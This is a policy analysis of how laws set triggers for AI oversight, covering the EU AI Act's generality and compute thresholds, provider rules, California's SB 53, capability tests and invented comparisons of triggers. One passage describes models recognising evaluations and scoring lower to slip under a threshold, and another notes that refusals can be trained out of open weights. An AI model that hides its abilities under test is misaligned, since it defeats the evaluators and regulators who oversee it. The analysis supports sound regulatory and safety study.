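The Commission admits that computation is an imperfect proxy. It chose the figure partly because many companies, some of them small, have to classify their own models and need something simple to check. It also took advice from experts its Joint Research Centre had brought together to help categorise models.

A more direct measure would be the share of a set of tasks that a model performs well enough. If there are n tasks, sᵢ is the model's score on task i, and c is the pass mark, then

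G = (number of tasks with sᵢ ≥ c) / n.

A model's measured generality depends heavily on how the tester divides up the tasks. Translation between 20 languages could count as one task or as 20 × 19 = 380. If a test set contained all 380 and 120 other tasks, a model that could only translate would pass 76% of it and look very general.

The pass mark matters just as much. Suppose one model scores 60% on each of ten tasks, while another scores 95% on one task and 5% on each of the others. With a pass mark of 50%, the first model passes all ten tasks and the second passes one. With a pass mark of 90%, the first passes none and the second still passes one, so the second counts as more general. Article 3(63) requires a model to perform its tasks "competently" but doesn't set a pass mark.

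Burden and colleagues (2025) proposed a framework that measures underlying abilities instead of counting tasks. As Sun and colleagues summarise it, the framework has four components: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. This should reduce the problem with translation, because all 380 language pairs draw on much the same abilities. But someone still has to choose the abilities. The Commission's criterion can include an image generator, which would probably do badly at logical reasoning. A model that designs proteins might do badly on all four components, even if it designed proteins very well.

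Tests like these come closer than computation to what Article 3(63) describes, though they take more work.

### Who is responsible when a general assistant screens job applicants?

Under Article 25, a company that didn't develop a system can still become its provider in three ways. It can put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The third way, in Article 25(1)(c), matters most for general systems and requires no technical change. CERRE works through several cases, all starting with a general-purpose chat system that its provider didn't release as high-risk.

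| What happens | Who provides a high-risk system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a recruiting tool on the system, which reads CVs and returns a ranked shortlist | The company | It gave the system a high-risk purpose |
| A company licenses the system for all its staff, and the human-resources department uses it to summarise CVs or compare candidates | Unclear | Employees still rank the candidates themselves |
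| University teachers use it to write exam questions and sample answers, then mark the exams by hand | Unclear | The system supports grading but doesn't grade anyone |
| The system's provider adds tools and planning, and the system starts doing high-risk work by itself | No clear answer | Nobody deployed it for that work |

CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary customers into providers of high-risk systems. An employer that used a general assistant in its human-resources department would have to assess a system that it didn't build and may not understand well. With a high threshold, an employer could use a general assistant without an assessment for work that would require one if a specialised tool did it.

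### What the May 2026 draft would change

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general system would be high-risk from the start if its seller's materials present it as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. The Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Terms of service that forbid use in recruitment wouldn't help a seller whose advertisements show the assistant shortlisting candidates. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) calls this effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems and expects it to be hard to rebut.

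This would also affect the customer. Article 25(1)(c) applies only to systems that weren't already high-risk. If the seller markets its assistant for all office work, including hiring, the seller is already the provider of a high-risk system, and the customer doesn't become the provider merely because its human-resources department uses the assistant to compare candidates. If the seller clearly rules out hiring in all its materials, a customer that turns the assistant into a screening tool can become the provider. The software and the use may be identical, but who has to carry out the assessment depends on the seller's wording. That follows from a definition based on the provider's intention, though it can leave the assessment to the party that knows less about the model.

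The draft also helps with CERRE's second case. According to DLA Piper, the main test for recruitment tools is whether they "materially influence" a decision about a person. Tools that rank, score or filter candidates typically do, while tools that only organise CV data, find duplicates or schedule interviews may not. An employee who asks the assistant to put candidates' degrees in a table is therefore probably using it in a low-risk way, but one who asks which of two candidates is stronger probably isn't. Asking for a CV summary falls in between, because a summary that omits someone's most relevant job could keep that person from getting an interview.

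Having a recruiter check the assistant's work wouldn't by itself remove a high-risk classification. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the draft, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. The Commission would also assess linked systems as a whole, including agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. A vendor couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent extract data from CVs, a second score them and a third sort the scores.

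This settles how much of an agentic system to assess, but not what to do when nobody chose its purpose. Suppose a manager asks an agent to "prepare for next week's interviews", and it decides to rank the applicants first. If the seller marketed the agent for any kind of office work, the draft's presumption might make the seller responsible. If the seller had carefully excluded hiring, it is unclear who is responsible under Article 25(1)(c), because the manager didn't ask for a ranking.

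The draft isn't binding, and consultation on it closed on 23 July 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still describes formal adoption as a future step. The Commission is also preparing guidelines on Article 25 that should explain the three ways of becoming a provider in more detail. Specific advice on agents may take longer. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November members of the Act's Advisory Forum were discussing agents only as a possible subject for future work.

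### Narrow models with dangerous uses

Suppose a laboratory uses 10²⁴ operations to train a model on protein sequences. A scientist describes a property, and the model proposes proteins that should have it. Most users want medicines or industrial enzymes, but someone could ask for a toxin.

Under the 2025 guidelines, this model would probably be treated the same way as the weather model. It writes proteins as strings of letters, but these are hardly language in the Commission's sense, because nobody can use them to hold a conversation or reason about a problem. Even if they counted as text, the model would fall under the exception because it does one narrow job. The areas on the high-risk list include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement, but not biological design. Unless the tool is part of a regulated product, neither of the Act's main sets of duties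 is likely to apply to it.

The Commission can't correct this by placing the model in the strictest tier. It may designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, but only if the model is general-purpose. Nannini and colleagues note that a model at the frontier of ability could in principle be too narrow to count as general-purpose. The tier exists because of dangerous capabilities, but the generality requirement excludes narrow models however dangerous they are. A legislature could list hazardous abilities that count even in narrow models, but that would be a rule about capability.

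### Weak models and locked ones

The opposite error, covering a model that poses little danger, is less serious. A language model with a billion parameters that barely passes 10²³ operations might do many tasks passably, such as writing letters, translating simple texts and summarising articles, but it would be little help to someone planning a cyberattack. The AI Act covers it anyway, but its provider mostly has to produce documents. If the model is open-source and the provider meets certain conditions, some of those duties don't apply. The same trigger would be much harder to justify if providers had to do months of safety testing.

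A company can also restrict a general-purpose model to one task. Suppose a bank uses one in a chatbot that answers only questions about opening hours and lost cards. The model is still general-purpose, but under Article 3(66) a system built on it is general-purpose only if the system itself can serve a variety of purposes. The bank's chatbot doesn't meet that definition if the restriction works.

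Whether the lock works depends on how the bank built it. If the bank instructs the model to refuse other subjects, a persistent customer may still talk it into writing software. If the model can only choose from thirty prepared answers, the customer can't use its other abilities. A regulator would have to examine the lock before accepting that the system was narrow. A working lock limits the kinds of harm the model can do, but not how severe they are. The same model would need far more oversight if a hospital confined it to recommending doses of anaesthetic.

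### Unforeseen uses and severe ones

A defender of generality could accept all these cases and reply that generality is useful for estimating how much of a system's future use a pre-release assessment will miss, and was never meant to measure severity. Suppose a provider has time to test 20 uses of a system. It could test every use of a transcription model that has only 20, but just 1% of the uses of a general assistant that has 2,000.

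The distinction is clearer if we write the expected harm from a system as

H = Σ pᵤhᵤ,

where pᵤ is how often people put the system to use u, and hᵤ is the average harm each time. Generality adds terms to the sum, many of which the provider can't anticipate, but it doesn't determine how large they are. Most of the assistant's 1,980 untested uses may be as harmless as writing limericks. For the protein model, the sum might have only two important terms, medicine and weapons, and the second could outweigh everything the assistant does.

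This reply seems right, and it supports the duties the AI Act attaches to general-purpose models. The developer can't assess every product that other companies will build, but it can tell those companies what the model does well and where it fails. A company building a recruiting tool can then assess that one use. Generality is therefore a reasonable entry trigger for duties to document a model and share information, but it is a poor tier trigger by itself, because the most general model isn't necessarily the one whose misuse would do the most damage.

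A yes-or-no test of generality is of little use for deciding when to re-assess a large language model, because the answer rarely changes. The European Commission treats a model as the same model for as long as its own provider keeps developing it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training computation. A much smaller change can give a model new uses, as Toolformer's did with about 0.1% of the original training computation.

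A more useful trigger would be whether a change makes new kinds of use possible. If the vendor of the coding agent connects it to email and personnel files, customers can easily use it for hiring or discipline, even though its model is no more general than before. The vendor should then reconsider which uses its original assessment covered, before any customer tries the new ones.

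## Would capability be a better trigger?

Capability is closer than learning, autonomy or generality to what a regulator wants to know, at least for harms that take real skill to cause, such as major cyberattacks. But it is slow to measure and easy to underestimate, so laws mostly rely on the amount of computation used to train a model. That amount doesn't change when an agent gains memory, tools or a better scaffold.

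### Why laws count computation instead

To find out whether the coding agent could break into a company's network, testers might build a copy of a typical network, leave some weaknesses in it and run the agent against it 50 times. They would then have to decide what success rate is worrying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

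1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Even an agent that succeeds only 2% of the time would give an attacker who ran it 100 times an 87% chance of getting in. Testers could easily miss this, because 50 runs have a 36% chance of producing no successes. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which isn't fully true of real attacks, since a defender may notice the early attempts. Even so, a good test needs many runs and people who know how attackers work.

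Training computation needs no such test, and the European Commission considers it "reasonably straightforward" to estimate.

### The EU's 10²⁵ presumption

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* describes these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. A model above the 10²⁵ threshold is presumed to have them. The legal test is therefore capability, and computation only shifts the burden of proof. A provider whose model crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue for an exception. Providers in this tier have to evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and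 attack.

If a trigger compares a model with the most advanced ones, the model can stop meeting it without becoming any less capable. Suppose a model released in 2026 can give a novice real help with a cyberattack. By 2028 newer models can do far more, so the old one no longer matches the most advanced, although it can still give the same help. The fixed presumption partly makes up for this, because the old model's training computation stays above 10²⁵ however much newer models improve.

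The fixed number has the opposite problem, since ordinary models eventually cross it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it hadn't committed to doing so. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note from earlier in the year listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. The note gave low priority to work on the law's criteria for systemic risk, which could replace the crude number with a better test.

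Those criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act, and the Commission must consider them when it designates a model. They include the number of parameters, the training data, the computation, the types of input and output, and the number of business and individual users. One criterion, on benchmarks and evaluations, includes how many tasks the model can do without further training, its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks", its autonomy and the tools it can use. The Act therefore lists generality, learning, autonomy and capability in a single criterion, as evidence of how risky a model is.

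The reference to learning is weaker than it looks, because a model with frozen weights can count as highly adaptable if it picks up a new task from a few examples or if a customer can easily train it further. The annex also sets no numerical thresholds for most of its criteria, so the Commission has to make the case for each model separately. That suits a handful of unusual models below 10²⁵, but it would be slow for hundreds.

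### The one-third rule

The one-third threshold for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model is also a presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the underlying test is whether the modification causes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

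Consider a model with 250 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data. By the approximation C ≈ 6ND, its training took

6 × (2.5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations,

so the line for a modification is 10²⁵. A company that trains the model further on 100 million tokens, which is a lot of text for one firm, uses about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or one part in 200,000 of the original. To reach the line, it would need almost 7 trillion tokens.

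Adding a memory file or a payment tool uses no training computation. Even if the operations used to write notes counted, the total would be tiny. A model with N = 250 billion parameters needs roughly 2N operations for each token it produces, so a 100-token note takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations. The agent would have to write 200 billion notes to reach 10²⁵ operations.

The threshold also rises with the size of the original model. A modification that takes 5 × 10²⁴ operations would make a company the provider if the original took 10²⁵, but not if it took 3 × 10²⁵. The rule therefore allows more change to larger models, which are usually the more capable ones.

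The European Commission has good reason to set the line this high. Thousands of firms make small adjustments to models, and it doesn't want all of them to take on a developer's duties. If a modifier can't know the original figure, the fallback for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The underlying test is whether the model changed significantly, so a small modification that gave it a dangerous new ability could in principle count. But most companies will do the calculation, find that they are far below the line and look no further.

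### How the Code of Practice reopens an assessment

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, handles later changes much better. It is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory with a systemic-risk model sends the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds.

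The Code gives examples of such grounds. A model's capabilities may change materially through further training, access to more tools or more computation when it runs. People may start to use the model differently or build it into different products. A serious incident may have occurred, or better testing methods may have shown the old assessment was wrong. If the provider makes the change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before it releases the changed version. For its most capable models, it normally has to send an update at least every six months, whether or not it has noticed a change.

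Suppose the provider of the coding agent's model plans to give it a command line and let it work for ten hours instead of one. The weights don't change, and the training computation stays at 3 × 10²⁵. Under the Code, the provider would first have to assess whether the new tool and the longer runs materially change what the model could do in a cyberattack, and would probably have to test it again.

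Under the Code, a provider tests for a change in capability after events it can see, such as a new tool or a longer time limit. A change in capability could not itself be the trigger, because nobody can tell whether one has happened without running a test.

It works less well when a customer makes the change. If the software firm connects the agent to its payment service, the provider may never hear about it, and the firm hasn't signed the Code. The provider would have to act if it learned that many customers were doing the same, but by then the agents would already be moving money.

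### California's law and New York's

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as initial training, and that most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* adds that later modifications count too. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ brings the company under the law.

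Capability matters more once a model is covered. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. An earlier version of the bill would also have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded those thresholds and what they did about it, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The law also has a re-assessment trigger. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and again when it releases a "substantially modified" version. Large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. One company could count the addition of a major new tool, while another might count only new training. That flexibility is useful while nobody knows the right answer, but it gives each company some control over how often it has to report.

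Critics think California has too little power to check what companies tell it. Under SB 53, ZwillGen notes, developers have 15 days to report critical safety incidents, or 24 hours in some cases, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns. For the same reason, they excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

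Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. They see the law as a way to collect evidence. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the law trusts them to design their own safety practices and publish their reasons, while government bodies check what they say. They consider several basic questions still open a year after the law passed, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also recommend that California improve its ability to carry out evaluations. On their account, trusting companies in this way is working, but most of the system for checking them has yet to be built, which is fairly close to what the critics say.

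California's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year and recommend changes. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that more models will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. The department can't change the threshold itself, so the legislature would have to amend the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Both states already require developers to publish safety frameworks and evaluate their frontier models, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

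### No federal threshold

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes federal legislation as largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. In September 2026, the leading developers signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, note that the accord is voluntary and that no new laws had followed by December.

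A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, a White House executive order and a blueprint from a frontier developer all appeared in one week in June (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Under the blueprint, federal law would adopt the California and New York laws and a similar Illinois bill, and states could no longer make their own. The same month, Anthropic (2026) published a framework with a lower compute threshold than California's and a different test of company size.

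| Rule or proposal | Training computation | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ | The model must be general-purpose; the Commission can designate models below the line | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶, including later training | Most duties need revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Main duties need revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
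| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | More than 10²⁵ | AI revenue above $500 million, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Proposal |

Anthropic's framework is meant to cover models with "strong enough capabilities to pose catastrophic risks", but every number in its criteria measures computation or money. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a capability threshold might make more sense.

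### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The developers already use capability thresholds in their safety policies. A typical threshold specifies an ability, a test for it and the safeguards a model needs once it has that ability. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. A model at this level needs strong safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, where it could help an expert create a new kind of threat, it also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's framework has similar "critical capability levels".

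Some of these policies also specify when to test a model again. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model needed a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computation with improvements in training methods. It also needed one after accumulating six months' worth of fine-tuning and other techniques for bringing out its abilities. Elapsed time is a crude measure of progress in scaffolds and prompts, but a compute threshold leaves that progress out. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now relies more on regular risk reports.

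Test results don't always show which side of a threshold a model is on. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stronger safeguards meant for models that could help make biological and similar weapons. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed that threshold, though it hadn't established that it had. Treating doubt as a reason for caution is sensible, but a company under more commercial pressure could decide that the same results didn't call for stronger safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but they write those frameworks and can revise them.

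### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to take over part of this job. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier.

*Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) summarises how capability-based oversight would work. Developers would assess a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, well before any release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine it for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Outside evaluators would have much the same access as employees, like the examiners whom regulators place inside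 banks.

In September, Amodei suggested two ways to pace the frontier: limiting the computation that companies spend on research into new capabilities, or blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. In November, Amodei preferred capability thresholds, run by a qualified agency, because they reward a company for making a model safer. Under a limit on computation, a company can only wait. *How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), likewise defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability.

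The speed limit has a different trigger, the arrival of a much stronger new model. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for each model that "advances the frontier". The company also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. All of this would apply before release, which rules on deployed systems don't cover.

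David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that they don't suit the many small custom models inside businesses. Anthropic's June framework would exempt most small companies through its revenue and spending tests. But according to Lawfare, startups dispute that such exemptions spare them. For example, a large customer could ask a small supplier for the same paperwork that the law requires from large suppliers.

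Exempting small models also carries risks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Sacks's objection is therefore strongest against applying every duty to every model, and much weaker against a threshold based on danger, which would exempt a company's invoice-sorting model.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's September essay by arguing that an industry in a race for money shouldn't regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race. The November proposals partly answer this objection by calling for binding law and an agency that can say no. But the agency would depend on the companies for access, and on people the companies have trained. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states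 should be free to pass stricter laws, but considers even Anthropic's safety standard badly inadequate. If he is right, a threshold copied from the industry's best current practice could be far too lenient.

Parekh describes the power to stop a training run as close to a licence to train. An agency could use that power to favour one company, and Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A clear threshold would help prevent such decisions, but only if the tests behind it are reliable.

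### What capability tests miss

A test measures a model inside a particular scaffold. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, a better scaffold raised one model's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. With a threshold of 40%, the regulator's decision would have depended on which scaffold the testers chose. The Code of Practice tells providers to test with tools and scaffolds like those people will use after release, and to make a serious effort to bring out hidden abilities. Neither instruction covers a scaffold that someone invents a year later.

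A regulator could allow for this by setting the threshold low. If better scaffolds might triple a model's score within a year, a regulator worried about 60% could act at 20%. Some models that never improve would then face unnecessary safeguards. How much unnecessary safeguarding is acceptable depends on the harm, and for help with a pandemic virus, the threshold should probably be well below the score that worries the regulator.

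Models can also recognise that they are in a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that this was becoming more common and made evaluations before release less reliable. Suppose a model can do half of a set of dangerous tasks but recognises 80% of them as tests, and on those it succeeds only 10% of the time. Its score is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%,

so it would pass below a threshold of 30%. Testers can look for this by training a copy of the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score leaps after a few examples, it probably had the ability already. They can also copy real work closely, so that the model has fewer clues. Both methods cost time, and neither can prove that nothing remains hidden.

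A capability threshold can also miss what a model learns after release. In another of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a model gradually becomes better able to help build a biological weapon through its use in a university laboratory. The threshold would cover the changed model only if someone ran the test again inside the laboratory.

### Computation that the thresholds don't count

A user can get more ability from a model by letting it work longer. Suppose again that the model has 250 billion parameters, and that each attempt to break into a system uses 100,000 tokens. A thousand attempts take about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one part in 600,000 of the training computation. If each attempt has the 2% chance of success from the earlier example, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Repeated attempts work best when the attacker can easily tell whether one succeeded, as in hacking, and less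 well for designing a pathogen, where checking each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can move ability below a threshold. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and has it write a trillion tokens of worked answers. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on them takes

6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³ operations,

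which is 2,500 times less. The small model won't match the large one, but it can come much closer than its own training computation suggests.

According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission says developers must count the original model's computation toward a distilled version's total. This works when a company distils its own model, though it also covers a small model that learned only spelling correction from the large one. The rule is harder to enforce when a company distils a rival's model, because it usually doesn't know how much computation went into that model and has little reason to find out. Chinese companies distil American models in this way, according to Lifland and colleagues, who expect that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones by leaving them weaker models to distil from. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took a more direct approach,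 covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computation for distilling them cost more than $5 million.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can change them. Training on 100 million tokens may be enough to remove a model's refusals, and as calculated above, that is a tiny fraction of what the one-third rule requires. So the person who does it doesn't become a provider under the Commission's numerical test. The original provider can't recall the copies, so an updated risk report would come too late to help.

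The assessment before release therefore has to include what a hostile user could do to the model. OpenAI tried this in August 2025 before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b. It trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this copy did not reach OpenAI's High capability level. That is a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests. However, it can't account for better training methods developed later, and the weights will still be available then.

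### Harm that takes no skill

Capability is a poor trigger where the harm comes from the decision a system makes. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation to decide whether people had been overpaid benefits. The calculation spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had no job and properly claimed support. The scheme unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people.

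The calculation was division by 26. It involved no training, and no capability test would have flagged it. The CV-ranking tool is more sophisticated but still does only one modest job, and a very weak version could do more harm than a good one by rejecting suitable people at random. Low capability can itself be the danger in systems like these. The AI Act's list of sensitive uses covers them for that reason, and a law based only on dangerous abilities would need a similar list alongside it.

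### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these failures, because they only want the threshold to decide which models deserve a closer look. *Ninety-five theses on AI* calls training computation an imperfect but robust proxy with "the immense virtue of simplicity". It recommends using thresholds temporarily to pick out the leading laboratories for safety tests and disclosures. It also argues that rules based on use or risk, such as the AI Act, often cover far more than rules about a specific technology.

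A filter can greatly reduce the amount of testing. Suppose, for illustration, that developers release 1,000 models in a year, five of them are dangerous, and a full capability test takes a specialist team three weeks. Testing every model would take 3,000 team-weeks, more than any regulator could staff. If a compute threshold selects 40 models, including four of the dangerous ones, testing those takes 120 team-weeks. The regulator could also give a one-day automated test to the 200 models just below the threshold, which might find the fifth dangerous model. This would add 40 team-weeks if a team has to supervise each test.

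The filter becomes less accurate over time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, below both California's line and the EU's. Bigger training budgets also push more harmless models above the line. Raising the line would exclude more harmless models but also miss more dangerous ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. No single number can fix both errors for long, so the regulator needs to use the results of the capability tests to adjust the filter. If the short tests below the line begin to find dangerous models, the regulator has a reason to lower it, even if that means more testing. If years of full tests find no dangerous models in a particular class of large models, the regulator can exempt that class.

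A trigger based on money has some of the same advantages as one based on computation. A company's accounts show its revenue and research spending, and officials can check them without examining a model. But these figures are an even poorer guide than computation to what a particular model can do, and a stolen or downloaded model is just as capable when its user has no revenue.

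## How do the triggers sort the same systems, and can they be combined?

Suppose a regulator is responsible for the 1,000 deployed systems below and applies each trigger to all of them. The numbers are invented, and a real market would contain a different mix.

| System | Number | Assumed details | Needs oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | 300 | Retrains every night and moves mail without asking | No |
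| Adaptive thermostat | 200 | Updates a small model of the household's habits and controls the heating | No |
| CV-ranker | 150 | Frozen; a recruiter reviews its list | Yes |
| Chatbot | 150 | Frozen, without tools, built on an older general-purpose model | No |
| Coding agent | 100 | Frozen weights and a memory file; acts without approval and could break into a company's network | Yes |
| Driverless shuttle | 50 | Frozen; carries passengers without a driver | Yes |
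| Biological-design model | 10 | Frozen; proposes proteins on request, and could propose a toxin | Yes |
| Dosing tool | 40 | Its weights keep updating on patients' results; a doctor approves each dose | Yes |

By these assumptions, 350 systems need oversight and 650 don't.

In this comparison, a system is autonomous if it acts without a person's approval, and general if it can do a wide range of tasks competently. It meets the capability test if it is skilled enough to help with a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon. The older chatbots lack that skill. A system meets the use test if its provider intends it for hiring, medical treatment or transport. The coding agents don't meet this test, because their sellers market them only for programming.

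| Trigger | Systems it covers | Correct catches | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in the weights | Spam filters, thermostats, dosing tools | 40 | 500 | 310 |
| Learning in the broad sense | Spam filters, thermostats, dosing tools, coding agents | 140 | 500 | 210 |
| Autonomy | Spam filters, thermostats, coding agents, shuttles | 150 | 500 | 200 |
| Generality | Chatbots, coding agents | 100 | 150 | 250 |
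| Capability | Coding agents, biological-design models | 110 | 0 | 240 |
| Intended use | CV-rankers, shuttles, dosing tools | 240 | 0 | 110 |

As a trigger, learning in the weights does worse than chance. It covers 540 systems, of which 40 need oversight, whereas a random selection of 540 would include about 189 that do. Counting memory as learning adds the 100 coding agents but removes none of the false alarms.

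Autonomy has almost the same totals as learning in the broad sense, but it covers the shuttles and misses the dosing tools. If autonomy were defined as choosing the means to a goal, it would no longer cover the spam filters and thermostats, which would remove all 500 false alarms. It would still cover the coding agents. Whether it covered the shuttles would be debatable, since a shuttle on a fixed route still chooses how to get past a parked van.

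The number of false alarms also depends on how many harmless systems the example contains. With 30 spam filters and 20 thermostats, the learning and autonomy triggers would each cause 50 false alarms instead of 500. The number of misses would stay the same, because the learning trigger misses a frozen shuttle however many spam filters there are.

The table weights every miss equally, but a regulator might not, because one biological-design model could do more harm than all 150 CV-rankers. Capability misses 240 systems and intended use misses 110, but a regulator worried mainly about mass casualties might still prefer capability, because the systems that intended use misses include every design model and every coding agent.

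### If chatbots need oversight too

People ask chatbots about medicines, debts and suicidal thoughts, so a regulator might reasonably decide that the 150 chatbots need oversight as well, which would bring the total to 500.

| Trigger | Correct catches | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in the weights | 40 | 500 | 460 |
| Learning in the broad sense | 140 | 500 | 360 |
| Autonomy | 150 | 500 | 350 |
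| Generality | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Capability | 110 | 0 | 390 |
| Intended use | 240 | 0 | 260 |

Generality rises from fifth place to first in correct catches and no longer raises any false alarms. Learning still raises 500 false alarms and catches no more systems than before. So the objection to generality, unlike the objection to learning, depends heavily on a judgement about chatbots.

### Triggers based on use

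Intended use correctly catches the most systems in the first count, because much of the harm AI can do comes from the job people give it. A mediocre ranking model is harmless when it sorts holiday photos, but it can do real damage when it sorts job applicants.

Under the EU's AI Act, the CV-rankers qualify as high-risk through Annex III, the list of sensitive uses. The shuttles and dosing tools can qualify through the product laws in Annex I, which cover vehicles (Skadden's *AI Act Update*, 2026) and medical devices (*High risk AI system guidance published*, 2026). For vehicles, most of the detailed requirements come from vehicle-safety law instead of the Act.

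The count of 240 assumes that the sellers of chatbots and coding agents have clearly ruled out high-risk uses in their sales material. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general system counts as high-risk if its seller hasn't done this. If none of the sellers had, the trigger would cover another 250 systems, a quarter of the total. In the first count, it would then correctly catch 340 systems, raise 150 false alarms and miss only 10 systems, all biological-design models.

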